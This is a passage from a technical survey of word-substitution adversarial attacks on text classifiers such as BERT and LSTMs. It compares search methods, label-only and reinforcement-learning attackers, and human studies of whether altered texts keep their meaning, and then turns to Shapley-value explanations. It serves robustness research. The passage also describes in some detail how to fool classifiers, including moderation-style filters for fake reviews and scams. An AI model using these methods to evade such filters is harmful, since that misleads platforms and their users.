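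The source of the replacements matters too. On AG News, PWWS lowered a CNN's accuracy only from 90.6% to 56.7%, while TextFooler lowered a similar network's accuracy from 91.5% to 1.5% by changing about as many words. TextFooler could choose from up to 50 neighbours per word, whereas PWWS uses WordNet, which lists only a few synonyms for many words. Ren and colleagues conclude that attacks work less well on tasks with more than two classes, but TextFooler's result does not fit that pattern.

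Success rates can also change when other researchers run the attack. Morris and colleagues measured a 73.0% success rate for the genetic search against an LSTM on IMDB, compared with 97.0% in the original paper. Their version used a stricter language-model check and changed only 4.0% of the words. For BAE's replacements against BERT, they measured 55.6%, compared with the 45.9% originally reported. Manna and Sett (2024) report in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* that TextAttack's developers found bugs in the original TextFooler code.

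### Why a greedy search is usually enough

A greedy search makes the best change at each step and never reverses it. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, worked out when this is a good strategy. Let f(S) be the highest probability of the wrong class that an attacker can reach by changing only the words at the positions in S. Finding the best S of a given size is NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

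The problem becomes easier if changes have diminishing returns. Suppose A is a set of positions, B contains A and possibly more, and i is a position outside both. The condition, called submodularity, is

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

This means that changing a word helps at least as much early on as after other changes. A greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of f for the same number of changes. For example, if the best five changes could raise the probability of the wrong class to 90%, five greedy changes would raise it to at least about 57%, which is enough to change the label when there are two classes.

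Lei and colleagues proved that the condition holds for a simplified CNN and for a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. The proof helps explain why greedy attacks succeed, but it doesn't cover more complicated, real classifiers such as BERT. It also assumes that the search compares all positions again after every change, whereas PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack fix the order of positions at the start.

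Ranking the words only once saves queries. Suppose a review has 200 words with 10 substitutes each, and the attack needs to change 10 words. An attack that ranks the words once uses 200 queries for the ranking and 100 to test substitutes. An attack that tests every substitute again after each change uses nearly 20,000.

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) measured what an attack loses by using the search that needs less computation. They varied only the search and kept the replacements and constraints the same. The table shows their results for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, with replacements from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning.

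| Search | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 48.8% | 49 |
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 53.6% | 59 |
| Ranked by PWWS score | 73.6% | 205 |
| Greedy, comparing all swaps after each change | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, keeping the 8 best texts | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 |

A particle swarm is another population method, in which each text borrows words from the best texts found so far. Taking the available synonyms into account, as PWWS does, closes most of the gap between deletion ranking and the best search. Deletion measures how much a word matters, but an important word may have no synonym that hurts the classifier. Comparing all swaps again after each change adds 5 points, and keeping several candidate texts at once adds less than 3.

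On the longer Yelp reviews, even deletion ranking succeeded almost as often as the best search, the particle swarm. Deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of the reviews with 364 queries each, while the particle swarm succeeded on 96.6% with 62,346. A long review gives the attacker more words to try, so a poor choice matters less.

The choice of replacements and constraints affected the success rate more than the search method did. On Rotten Tomatoes, the greedy search that compares all swaps succeeded on 78.6% of the texts when the replacements came from HowNet, and on 20.6% when they came from counter-fitted embeddings.

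A random order weakened the attack much more in Jin and colleagues' test than in these. BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under attack was 68.3% when they picked words at random and 11.5% when they picked them by importance. They held the share of changed words constant, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it had tried every word. A good ranking mainly reduces the number of edits an attack needs, which agrees with the left-to-right test of PWWS.

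A greedy search fails when two changes work only as a pair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack may change two words and the wrong class starts with a probability of 5%. Swaps A and B each raise it to 6%, but together they raise it to 70%. Swap C raises it to 20%, or to 25% together with A or B. A greedy search starts with C and ends at 25%. A beam search that keeps the three best texts after the first round still has those with A and B, so it finds the pair in the second round. For example, "not" and the adjective after it can interact in this way, because the effect of one depends on the other.

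The constraints can also make an early mistake permanent. If they limit how much the whole text may differ from the original, a swap that achieves little leaves less room for later swaps.

Alzantot and colleagues reported that their genetic search succeeded on 97% of reviews, while a greedy version succeeded on only 52%. This comparison is weak evidence about the greedy attacks above, because their greedy version still picked the words to change at random.

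### When the attacker sees only the label

All of these searches need probabilities or logits. A single swap rarely changes the label, so an attacker who sees only labels could not tell which swaps helped.

Label-only attacks, also called hard-label attacks, usually start from a misclassified text and work back towards the original. They first replace many words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then put the original words back one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label stays wrong. Finally, they try other synonyms for the words that still differ, to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

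*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four such attacks on BERT, tested on the textual entailment dataset SNLI. Each of the four reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.3%, compared with 4.0% for TextFooler. They used 1,000 queries per text, while TextFooler used 60, and they changed between 15.9% and 19.9% of the words, while TextFooler changed 18.5%.

The identical accuracies make sense if the attacks share the same starting procedure. An attack succeeds once it finds a misclassified text, and the later steps only make that text more similar to the original. Hiding the probabilities thus increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't prevent the attack. A service could still gain some protection by limiting the number of queries.

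### Training the attacker

The attacks described so far start a new search for each text. RL-ATTACK instead uses reinforcement learning, or training through rewards, to teach a model which replacements work against a particular classifier. The model is a BERT model that proposes words for masked positions. Training changes only its last layers, which contain about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters.

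In each training step, the attacker replaces words at random positions and queries the victim. The reward is

r = α · [C(y | x) − C(y | x′)] + (1 − α) · Sim(x, x′)

where C is the victim's confidence in the correct label and Sim is the similarity of the two texts. Training makes the proposed words more likely in proportion to the reward that they earned. It needs no gradients from the victim, only its confidence. When the attack runs, it finds the three most influential tokens by removing or masking each in turn, and tries up to 40 proposals for each.

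Chen and colleagues compared the trained attacker with the same attacker before training. MNLI is another entailment dataset. Its two versions differ in whether the test texts come from the same kinds of sources as the training texts.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy, trained attacker | Queries | BERT's accuracy, untrained attacker | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% | 13 | 5.7% | 18 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9% | 15 | 3.0% | 14 |
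| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% | 16 | 2.1% | 32 |

Training helped on all three datasets, but the untrained attacker was already very effective. On both versions of MNLI, the untrained attacker lowered accuracy further than TextFooler, which left it at 9.6% and 8.3%. This is partly because RL-ATTACK can use any token. In one example, it changed BERT's answer by replacing the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", producing "peopleg". Chen and colleagues also set α to 1 in these tests, which removes similarity from the reward. The low query counts exclude queries made during training. The results show that an attacker can learn a classifier's weak points, but not that it could do as well with synonyms alone.

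### Why synonyms can change the answer

One explanation is that classifiers rely on words that predict the label in their training data. Training reinforces any pattern that helps a model label the examples. If "highly recommend" occurs almost only in favourable reviews, the model can label many of them correctly from that phrase, so training does little to make it use the rest of the text. Li, Ma and colleagues concluded this because BERT-Attack had to change so few words in long reviews. In one case, it changed the label of a favourable review by replacing "highly recommend" with "inordinately recommend".

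Experiments that vary the order in which words are replaced support this view. On matched MNLI, BERT-Attack cut accuracy to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, but only to 27.2% when it started with the least important, even though it changed more words in the second case. People who write adversarial texts by hand also do better when they change influential words. But *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found a correlation of only 0.26 between the saliency of the replaced words and success, so importance leaves much of their success unexplained.

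A classifier's reliance on a few words explains why removing them affects its prediction, but not fully why replacing them with synonyms does too. The model must also treat the synonym differently from the original word, which can happen when the synonym is rare. A training step adjusts a word's embedding only when the word occurs in the text, so the embedding of a word that occurs only twice stays close to its starting values. If those values happen to point towards the wrong class, training does little to correct them. "Inordinately" is much rarer than "highly", so the model has had few chances to learn that the rarer word can strengthen praise.

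Training on large amounts of general text should reduce this problem, because the model sees rare words more often. BERT held up better than the LSTM under TextFooler, with 13.6% accuracy on IMDB compared with 0.3%. Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute BERT's greater resistance to its size and earlier training. Embeddings may matter even without that training. On IMDB, BAE's success rate was 88.8% against Morris and colleagues' LSTMs, which had ordinary embeddings, and 73.2% against Garg and Ramakrishnan's, which had counter-fitted embeddings that place synonyms close together. Morris and colleagues had expected this difference, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

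Testing altered texts on a second model helps separate the two explanations. If the weakness came only from patterns in the training data, models trained on the same data should share it. Jin and colleagues found that they often don't. On IMDB, BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the texts that fooled the LSTM, and the LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of those that fooled BERT, so much of the weakness there seems specific to each model. On SNLI, models correctly classified between 49.4% and 67.7% of the texts that fooled another model, so they shared more of their errors.

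## Do altered texts keep their meaning, and do people notice the changes?

Word-substitution attacks use automatic similarity scores to decide whether an altered text is acceptable, so their success rates are only as reliable as those scores. When researchers asked people instead, they found that many of the altered texts had changed in meaning and that readers could tell more than half had been altered. Image attacks can avoid both problems because a change too small to see is often enough to fool the classifier.

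### Four constraints

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the requirements for altered texts into four constraints and illustrates each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text means the same as before | "a winter's day" |
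| Grammar | The change adds no errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Edit distance | Few characters change | Garbled words such as "5umm3r's" |
| No suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone disguising a plagiarized essay needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated document may know someone has altered it, and they won't mind as long as the content is intact.

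Morris and colleagues applied these constraints to the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues and to TextFooler. Jin and colleagues had presented TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the labels that people assign. For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier, next to the originals. Ten people per text rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4.

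People's judgments of whether an altered text keeps its meaning depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs.

LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic search's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". To test whether people notice the changes, Morris and colleagues mixed original sentences from Rotten Tomatoes with sentences altered by TextFooler and asked participants which ones a computer had altered. Participants were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They labeled 57.0% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals as altered.

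### Stricter limits, fewer successes

Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set new limits for TextFooler. The adjusted attack requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the old and new texts, and it rejects any change that LanguageTool marks as an error. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, adjusted attack | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, adjusted attack |
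|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

People also found the new texts harder to spot, and were right 58.8% of the time. The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 52.9% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, compared with 28.7% without the limit on text similarity and 11.6% without the grammar check.

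These low rates are an inexact measure of how many valid adversarial texts exist. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that the new limits also exclude word swaps that people accept. But the adjusted attack still lets some errors through. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form in 1,039 news items, and LanguageTool flagged only 0.97 errors per text. They observed that the adjusted attack often makes such changes because different forms of one word have very similar embeddings.

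### Many substitutes are not synonyms

Chiang and Lee also examined the substitute words. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS, the attack that uses WordNet, pools them, so it can pick one that doesn't fit the context. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" fits. "Urge" is a synonym for another sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home.

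When PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news texts, only 20.2% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% matched a different sense of it. A program identified the senses, so these shares are approximate. Other sources of substitutes did worse by this measure. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. Some of the remaining neighbours may still be acceptable, because WordNet doesn't list every usable substitute and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge them.

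A similarity score for the whole text is meant to filter out bad substitutes, but it is only weakly sensitive to meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, the score fell about as much as when they used synonyms.

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 100 word swaps from each of four attacks on BERT. The workers saw each swap in a short stretch of text and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was above 5, "somewhat agree". 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, compared with 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE did worst even though it required a text similarity of 0.936, the highest of the four.

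Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete texts were valid. If a share q of swaps is valid and the swaps are independent, all i swaps in a text are valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, this probability is 24% for one swap, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps in each text, they concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

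That figure is an estimate, since nobody judged the complete texts. Hauser and colleagues think it overstates how many texts are valid, because people are probably less willing to accept several changes together than each one alone. But the formula could also understate that number if valid swaps tend to occur together in the same texts.

They also found that TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text could drift far from the original in small steps. Comparing with the original reduced the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp, with the limits otherwise unchanged.

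### A changed label and a clumsy sentence

An altered text may no longer fit its original label, or it may still fit the label but read badly. Success rates don't distinguish between these failures. Two TextFooler attacks on BERT, published by Morris and colleagues, show the difference.

In the first, a review said that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. A reader would probably call the new sentence negative too, in which case BERT's new label is correct and the text is not an adversarial example.

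In the second, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT again switched its prediction to negative. The new phrase is odd and might make a reader suspicious, but it still reads as praise, so it is an adversarial example.

Preserving a text's meaning is also different from preserving its correct label. One of the older attacks that Singh and colleagues ran for comparison replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday", which misstates a fact but doesn't affect the text's topic or sentiment. Conversely, Morris and colleagues note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but could change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

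### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured both failures on a larger scale. Papers introducing attacks had usually relied on a few judges, such as two for TextFooler and three for BERT-Attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people and used more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. The altered texts came from nine word-substitution attacks on DistilBERT.

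The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they chose the computer, they marked the words that they thought it had changed.
2. They saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and had to pick that many.
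3. They saw the same four texts next to the originals and judged whether the changes had added errors or altered the meaning.

Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the attack's effect than the 28% error rate on altered texts, because people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts.

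They flagged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones as computer-altered. This is 69.5% accuracy on an equal mix of the two, almost the same as in the smaller test by Morris and colleagues.

The next table compares these results with the ratings of single swaps for the four attacks that both studies covered.

| Attack | Swaps that preserve meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts given the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Texts flagged as altered (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
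|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Attacks that preserve meaning better also preserve the label better, but they are not harder to notice. Of the four attacks, people were least suspicious of BAE's texts, yet they labelled those texts only slightly more accurately than if they had guessed, because words that fit the context can still reverse the meaning.

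The table also shows that the number of attacks that count as successful depends heavily on whether the altered text must keep its meaning or only its correct label. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve meaning, which supports their conclusion that BERT is much more robust than attack papers suggest. But readers gave TextFooler's texts the correct label almost as often as they did unaltered texts. If an adversarial example only has to keep its label, most of TextFooler's successes on reviews are real classifier errors. This may not hold for tasks such as fact-checking, where a small change in meaning can change the correct answer.

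Participants found 52.38% of the altered words when they knew how many to look for. Without that number, they found 45.28% of the altered words in the texts they flagged. Chance accounts for part of this, because someone who picks words at random in a text with a quarter of its words altered will find a quarter of them on average. For TextFooler, participants found 54.7% of the altered words, compared with roughly 24% expected by chance.

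They said that the changes added grammatical errors in 40.6% of the texts, whereas LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammatical errors did not make people more suspicious, but this finding is doubtful. People were asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar. If the published figures record their answers, people flagged 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered correct, which contradicts the reported finding.

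Texts with more altered words seemed more suspicious and less clear, and they preserved less of the original meaning. The number of altered words did not affect whether people gave the correct label, perhaps because one word can reverse a review's meaning. Another of TextFooler's attacks changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

Because people are more suspicious of texts with more changes, the 60.33% may be too high for typical attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words altered. In the first part, about 78% of the judgements of TextFooler's texts were of texts with more than 20% of their words altered. By comparison, TextFooler altered 18.9% of words on average when Morris and colleagues ran it on Rotten Tomatoes, and it needs to alter a much smaller share of the words in long reviews.

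Human evaluations from 2025 differ widely. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that judges found 7% of one team's altered texts from a fact-checking dataset preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This team scored lowest of those judged, but 96% of its texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic changes.

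*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), by contrast, found synonym swaps hard to spot in academic papers, even for experienced readers who knew the text had been altered. A few swaps are easier to hide in a long paper than in a 50-word review. *Q-FAKER* (2025), whose attack never queries the model it targets, reports good ratings for meaning and naturalness, but from only four evaluators.

### Image changes too small to see

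The budget ε must be very small for people to miss a change to an image. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed each of 330 people ten bird photographs in five versions: the original and versions with changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 per value. Participants first saw examples of altered images and then judged whether each picture was altered. They almost always missed changes of 1/255 but noticed more than 80% of those at 8/255.

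At the smallest change, 1/255, a set of standard attacks cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, on these birds from 73.7% to 0.15%. Networks trained to resist attacks did better. The best still scored 44.0% at 1/255 and fell to 5.6% only at 8/255, where most people notice the change. Such training can therefore force an image attacker to make visible changes.

The visibility of noise at a given budget depends on the picture and the kind of noise. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise that prevents image generators from imitating a person's face. Viewers did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

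In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 20 image attacks on computer science students and collected 1,526 responses. One group saw each altered image next to its original, another saw it with three unaltered images from the same dataset, and a third saw it alone. Attacks that add noise to the input mostly used a budget of 8/255. Students who saw the originals noticed 62.0% of these images and also flagged 5.2% of unaltered ones. Those who saw only the reference images noticed 49.4% and flagged 12.5% of unaltered ones.

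At this common budget, image attacks are barely harder to notice than word substitutions. Students who were given reference images flagged altered images 37 percentage points more often than unaltered ones, while the readers tested by Dyrmishi and colleagues flagged altered texts 39 points more often. The studies are too different for a precise comparison, but they suggest that image attacks have an advantage because attackers can choose a smaller budget, which is not possible with a word substitution. One image attack that searches for the smallest effective change went unnoticed in more than three quarters of cases, even next to the original.

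Image attacks that don't limit pixel changes also lose the advantage of being imperceptible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested three attacks that recolour images and three that use image-generation models. Ratings from 346 people showed that none of the six produced imperceptible changes.

Large pixel changes can make an image's original label incorrect, as word substitutions can for a text. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a test in which 349 people classified handwritten digits. They classified 90% correctly when an attack had distorted up to about 14% of the image, but only 71% when it had distorted more.

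Subtle image changes can also influence people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report three experiments with almost 400 participants each. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the version that neural networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This small bias in a forced choice does not mean that people would label the picture differently.

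### Readers who never see the original

Altered images are harder to notice without the originals. Students noticed 98.6% of images altered with a photo filter when they saw the originals, but only 33% to 39% when they did not. For text, the 60.33% figure already comes from readers who had no original, so defenders of word-substitution attacks cannot discount it by arguing that readers in practice have nothing to compare with. If a substitution changes the correct label, for example by making a favourable review read as unfavourable, the text fails as an adversarial example whether or not anyone sees the original.

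Much online text is clumsy, but this only partly hides the changes in altered texts. In both text studies, people suspected about a fifth of the genuine reviews and suspected altered texts about three times as often.

A stronger reply is that the participants knew some texts were altered and were looking for them. Ordinary readers have no such warning and would probably notice less. If attacks are rare, even readers who are looking for altered texts would mostly flag genuine ones. At the rates Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, a moderator who read 1,000 reviews, 10 of them altered, would flag 6 altered reviews and 212 genuine ones.

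The attacker's goal determines whether readers' reactions matter. A scam message has to persuade someone after it gets past the filter, so awkward wording can ruin it. But a fake review meant only to raise a product's average rating can succeed even if nobody reads it.

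## What does a Shapley value say about a word?

A word's Shapley value measures how much the word contributed to a classifier's prediction. It is the average change in the classifier's output when the word is added to those already present, over all the orders in which the text's words could be added. The method comes from game theory and works with any classifier, but exact values take far too long to compute for most texts.

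### Dividing a payout

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how players who earn a payout together should divide it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives an example in which three men earn a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so together they earn $5.

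If each man received only what the group would lose without him, the first would get $1 and the others nothing, leaving $4 undistributed. Shapley instead imagines the men joining one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each man the average amount he adds. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him, so he gets $3. The second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after him, so he gets $2. The third adds nothing and gets nothing.

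For a text classifier, the players are the n words of a text. The payout v(S) is the predicted probability of a class when only the words in the set S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of words that does not contain i. The second bracket is what the word adds to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

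Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all words) − v(no words).
- Symmetry: two words that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a word that never changes the output gets 0.
- Additivity: if a classifier adds the scores of two models, a word's value is the sum of its values for the two models.

### Words that can stand in for each other

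Suppose a classifier judges the text "brilliant hilarious film", and call the words a, b and c. In this invented example, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 with no words, 0.8 with only a or only b, and 0.5 with only c. The probability is 0.9 with a and b, 0.8 with a and c or with b and c, and 0.9 with all three.

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
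| a, c, b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result. For a, the four possible sets S are the empty set, {b}, {c} and {b, c}, so the value is ⅓ · 0.3 + ⅙ · 0.1 + ⅙ · 0.3 + ⅓ · 0.1 = 0.2. The three values add up to 0.4, which is 0.9 − 0.5.

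Removing one word at a time from the full text lowers the probability by 0.1 for a, 0.1 for b and 0 for c, which adds up to only 0.2. When "brilliant" is missing, "hilarious" still keeps the probability of a favourable review high, so each word looks less important than it is. The Shapley value avoids this by also counting the orders in which "brilliant" comes first.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) gives a more extreme case, in which either of two words alone raises a score from 0 to 2 and both together also give 2. Removing either word from the pair leaves the score at 2, but each has a Shapley value of 1. Removal can also overstate importance. If the score is 2 only when both words are present and 0 otherwise, removing either one lowers it by 2, although the two words together add only 2. Each word's Shapley value is again 1.

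TextFooler ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, so it can underrate words that convey the same message, which are common in long reviews. Shapley values treat such words more evenly but do not show that the words overlap. In the worked example, a and b would still get the same values if each added 0.2 whether or not the other was present.

### Estimating the values

Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires the classifier's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n words. A 20-word text has 1,048,576 subsets, which would take about 17 minutes at 1,000 texts per second. A 43-word text, the average length in AG News, would take 279 years.

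The simplest approximation is to add the words in several random orders and average what each word adds. Each order still takes about one classifier run per word. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) describes a common practice of sampling only 2n + 1 subsets for n words, or 41 for the 20-word text.

Lundberg and Lee named their approach SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. Their KernelSHAP method estimates all the values together by regression. It looks for one number per word so that v(no words), plus the numbers of the words in S, comes as close as possible to v(S). The numbers must add up to v(all words) − v(no words), and the squared error for a subset of s words has the weight

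(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all subsets with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. In the worked example, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 predict a probability of 0.7 for a alone, where the classifier gives 0.8, but no other numbers that add up to 0.4 fit better overall. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of subsets.

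DeepSHAP needs white-box access but far fewer runs. It compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input, then passes the difference in the output back through the layers. At each layer, it divides the difference among the units that feed into that layer, until every input feature has a share.

For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). The sum inside the brackets rises from −1 to 2, and x₁ causes two thirds of that rise. The unit's output rises from 0 to 2, so DeepSHAP assigns 1.33 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP's values also add up to 2, but they are approximate because it treats the unit as linear between the reference and the input.

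### What it means for a word to be absent

A player can be left out of a game, but a classifier needs some input in place of a missing word. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over all inputs that share the features in S. Few real texts have the same words in the same places, so there is little data to average over. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that this definition gives counterintuitive results when data are sparse.

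*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common replacements for a removed feature: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features, and values drawn conditional on the remaining features. Each produces different Shapley values. The four properties don't determine which is right, because they specify how to divide v but not how to define it.

Replacements that fit the context can introduce evidence of their own. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examined a BERT classifier that labelled "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One step in the Shapley calculation measures what "plot" adds to "is fun but" when "confusing" is absent. When "brief" replaced "confusing", the probability of "negative" was 0.03 with "plot" and 0.51 with "practice" in its place. "Plot" therefore seemed to count strongly against the negative label, although Lu's reference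 ranking placed it second among the words that supported that label.

A fixed token avoids this problem, but it may not be neutral either. BERT has a mask token, which stands for a hidden word during its original training, and a padding token, which fills up short inputs. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested a language model on inputs made up entirely of one or the other. With 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding tokens. The choice of token therefore changes v(no words) and the total that the Shapley values must add up to.

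Deleting the word can create a different statement. *TabSHAP* (2026) notes that removing the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", so it masks each whole entry as one unit.

Heavily masked texts differ from the complete texts used for fine-tuning, whatever replaces the masked words. KernelSHAP relies on many of these masked texts. With its weights, about 15% of the subsets it samples for a 20-word text contain only one word.

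*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in that training. The model's output for this token depends largely on incidental factors such as the random starting values, yet every explanation is measured against that output.

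Hase and colleagues also removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how well classifiers still performed with each of five replacement methods. The best two were the mask token and a setting that makes the network ignore the removed positions. On SST-2, replacing the embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Filling the gaps with tokens proposed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

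Other models may be less sensitive. *SyntaxShap* (2024) found little difference for the language model Mistral 7B between ignoring tokens and replacing them with random ones, and only a slight difference for the older GPT-2.

One remedy is to include masked texts in training. In tests by Hase and colleagues, this raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. But it produces a new classifier, so it cannot help explain one that is already in use.

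Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its logits with a small linear formula, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete inputs. The correction reduced the shift in predictions for several kinds of data, including medical questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Their main evidence that SHAP values also improved comes from brain scans. The correction could also hide real effects, because a prediction should change when the mask removes the decisive words.

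### Two runs, two explanations

KernelSHAP picks its subsets at random, so two runs on the same text can give different values. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measures this variation for BERT on 500 Yelp reviews, using five random seeds. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if two runs rank the words in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

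| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words among the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
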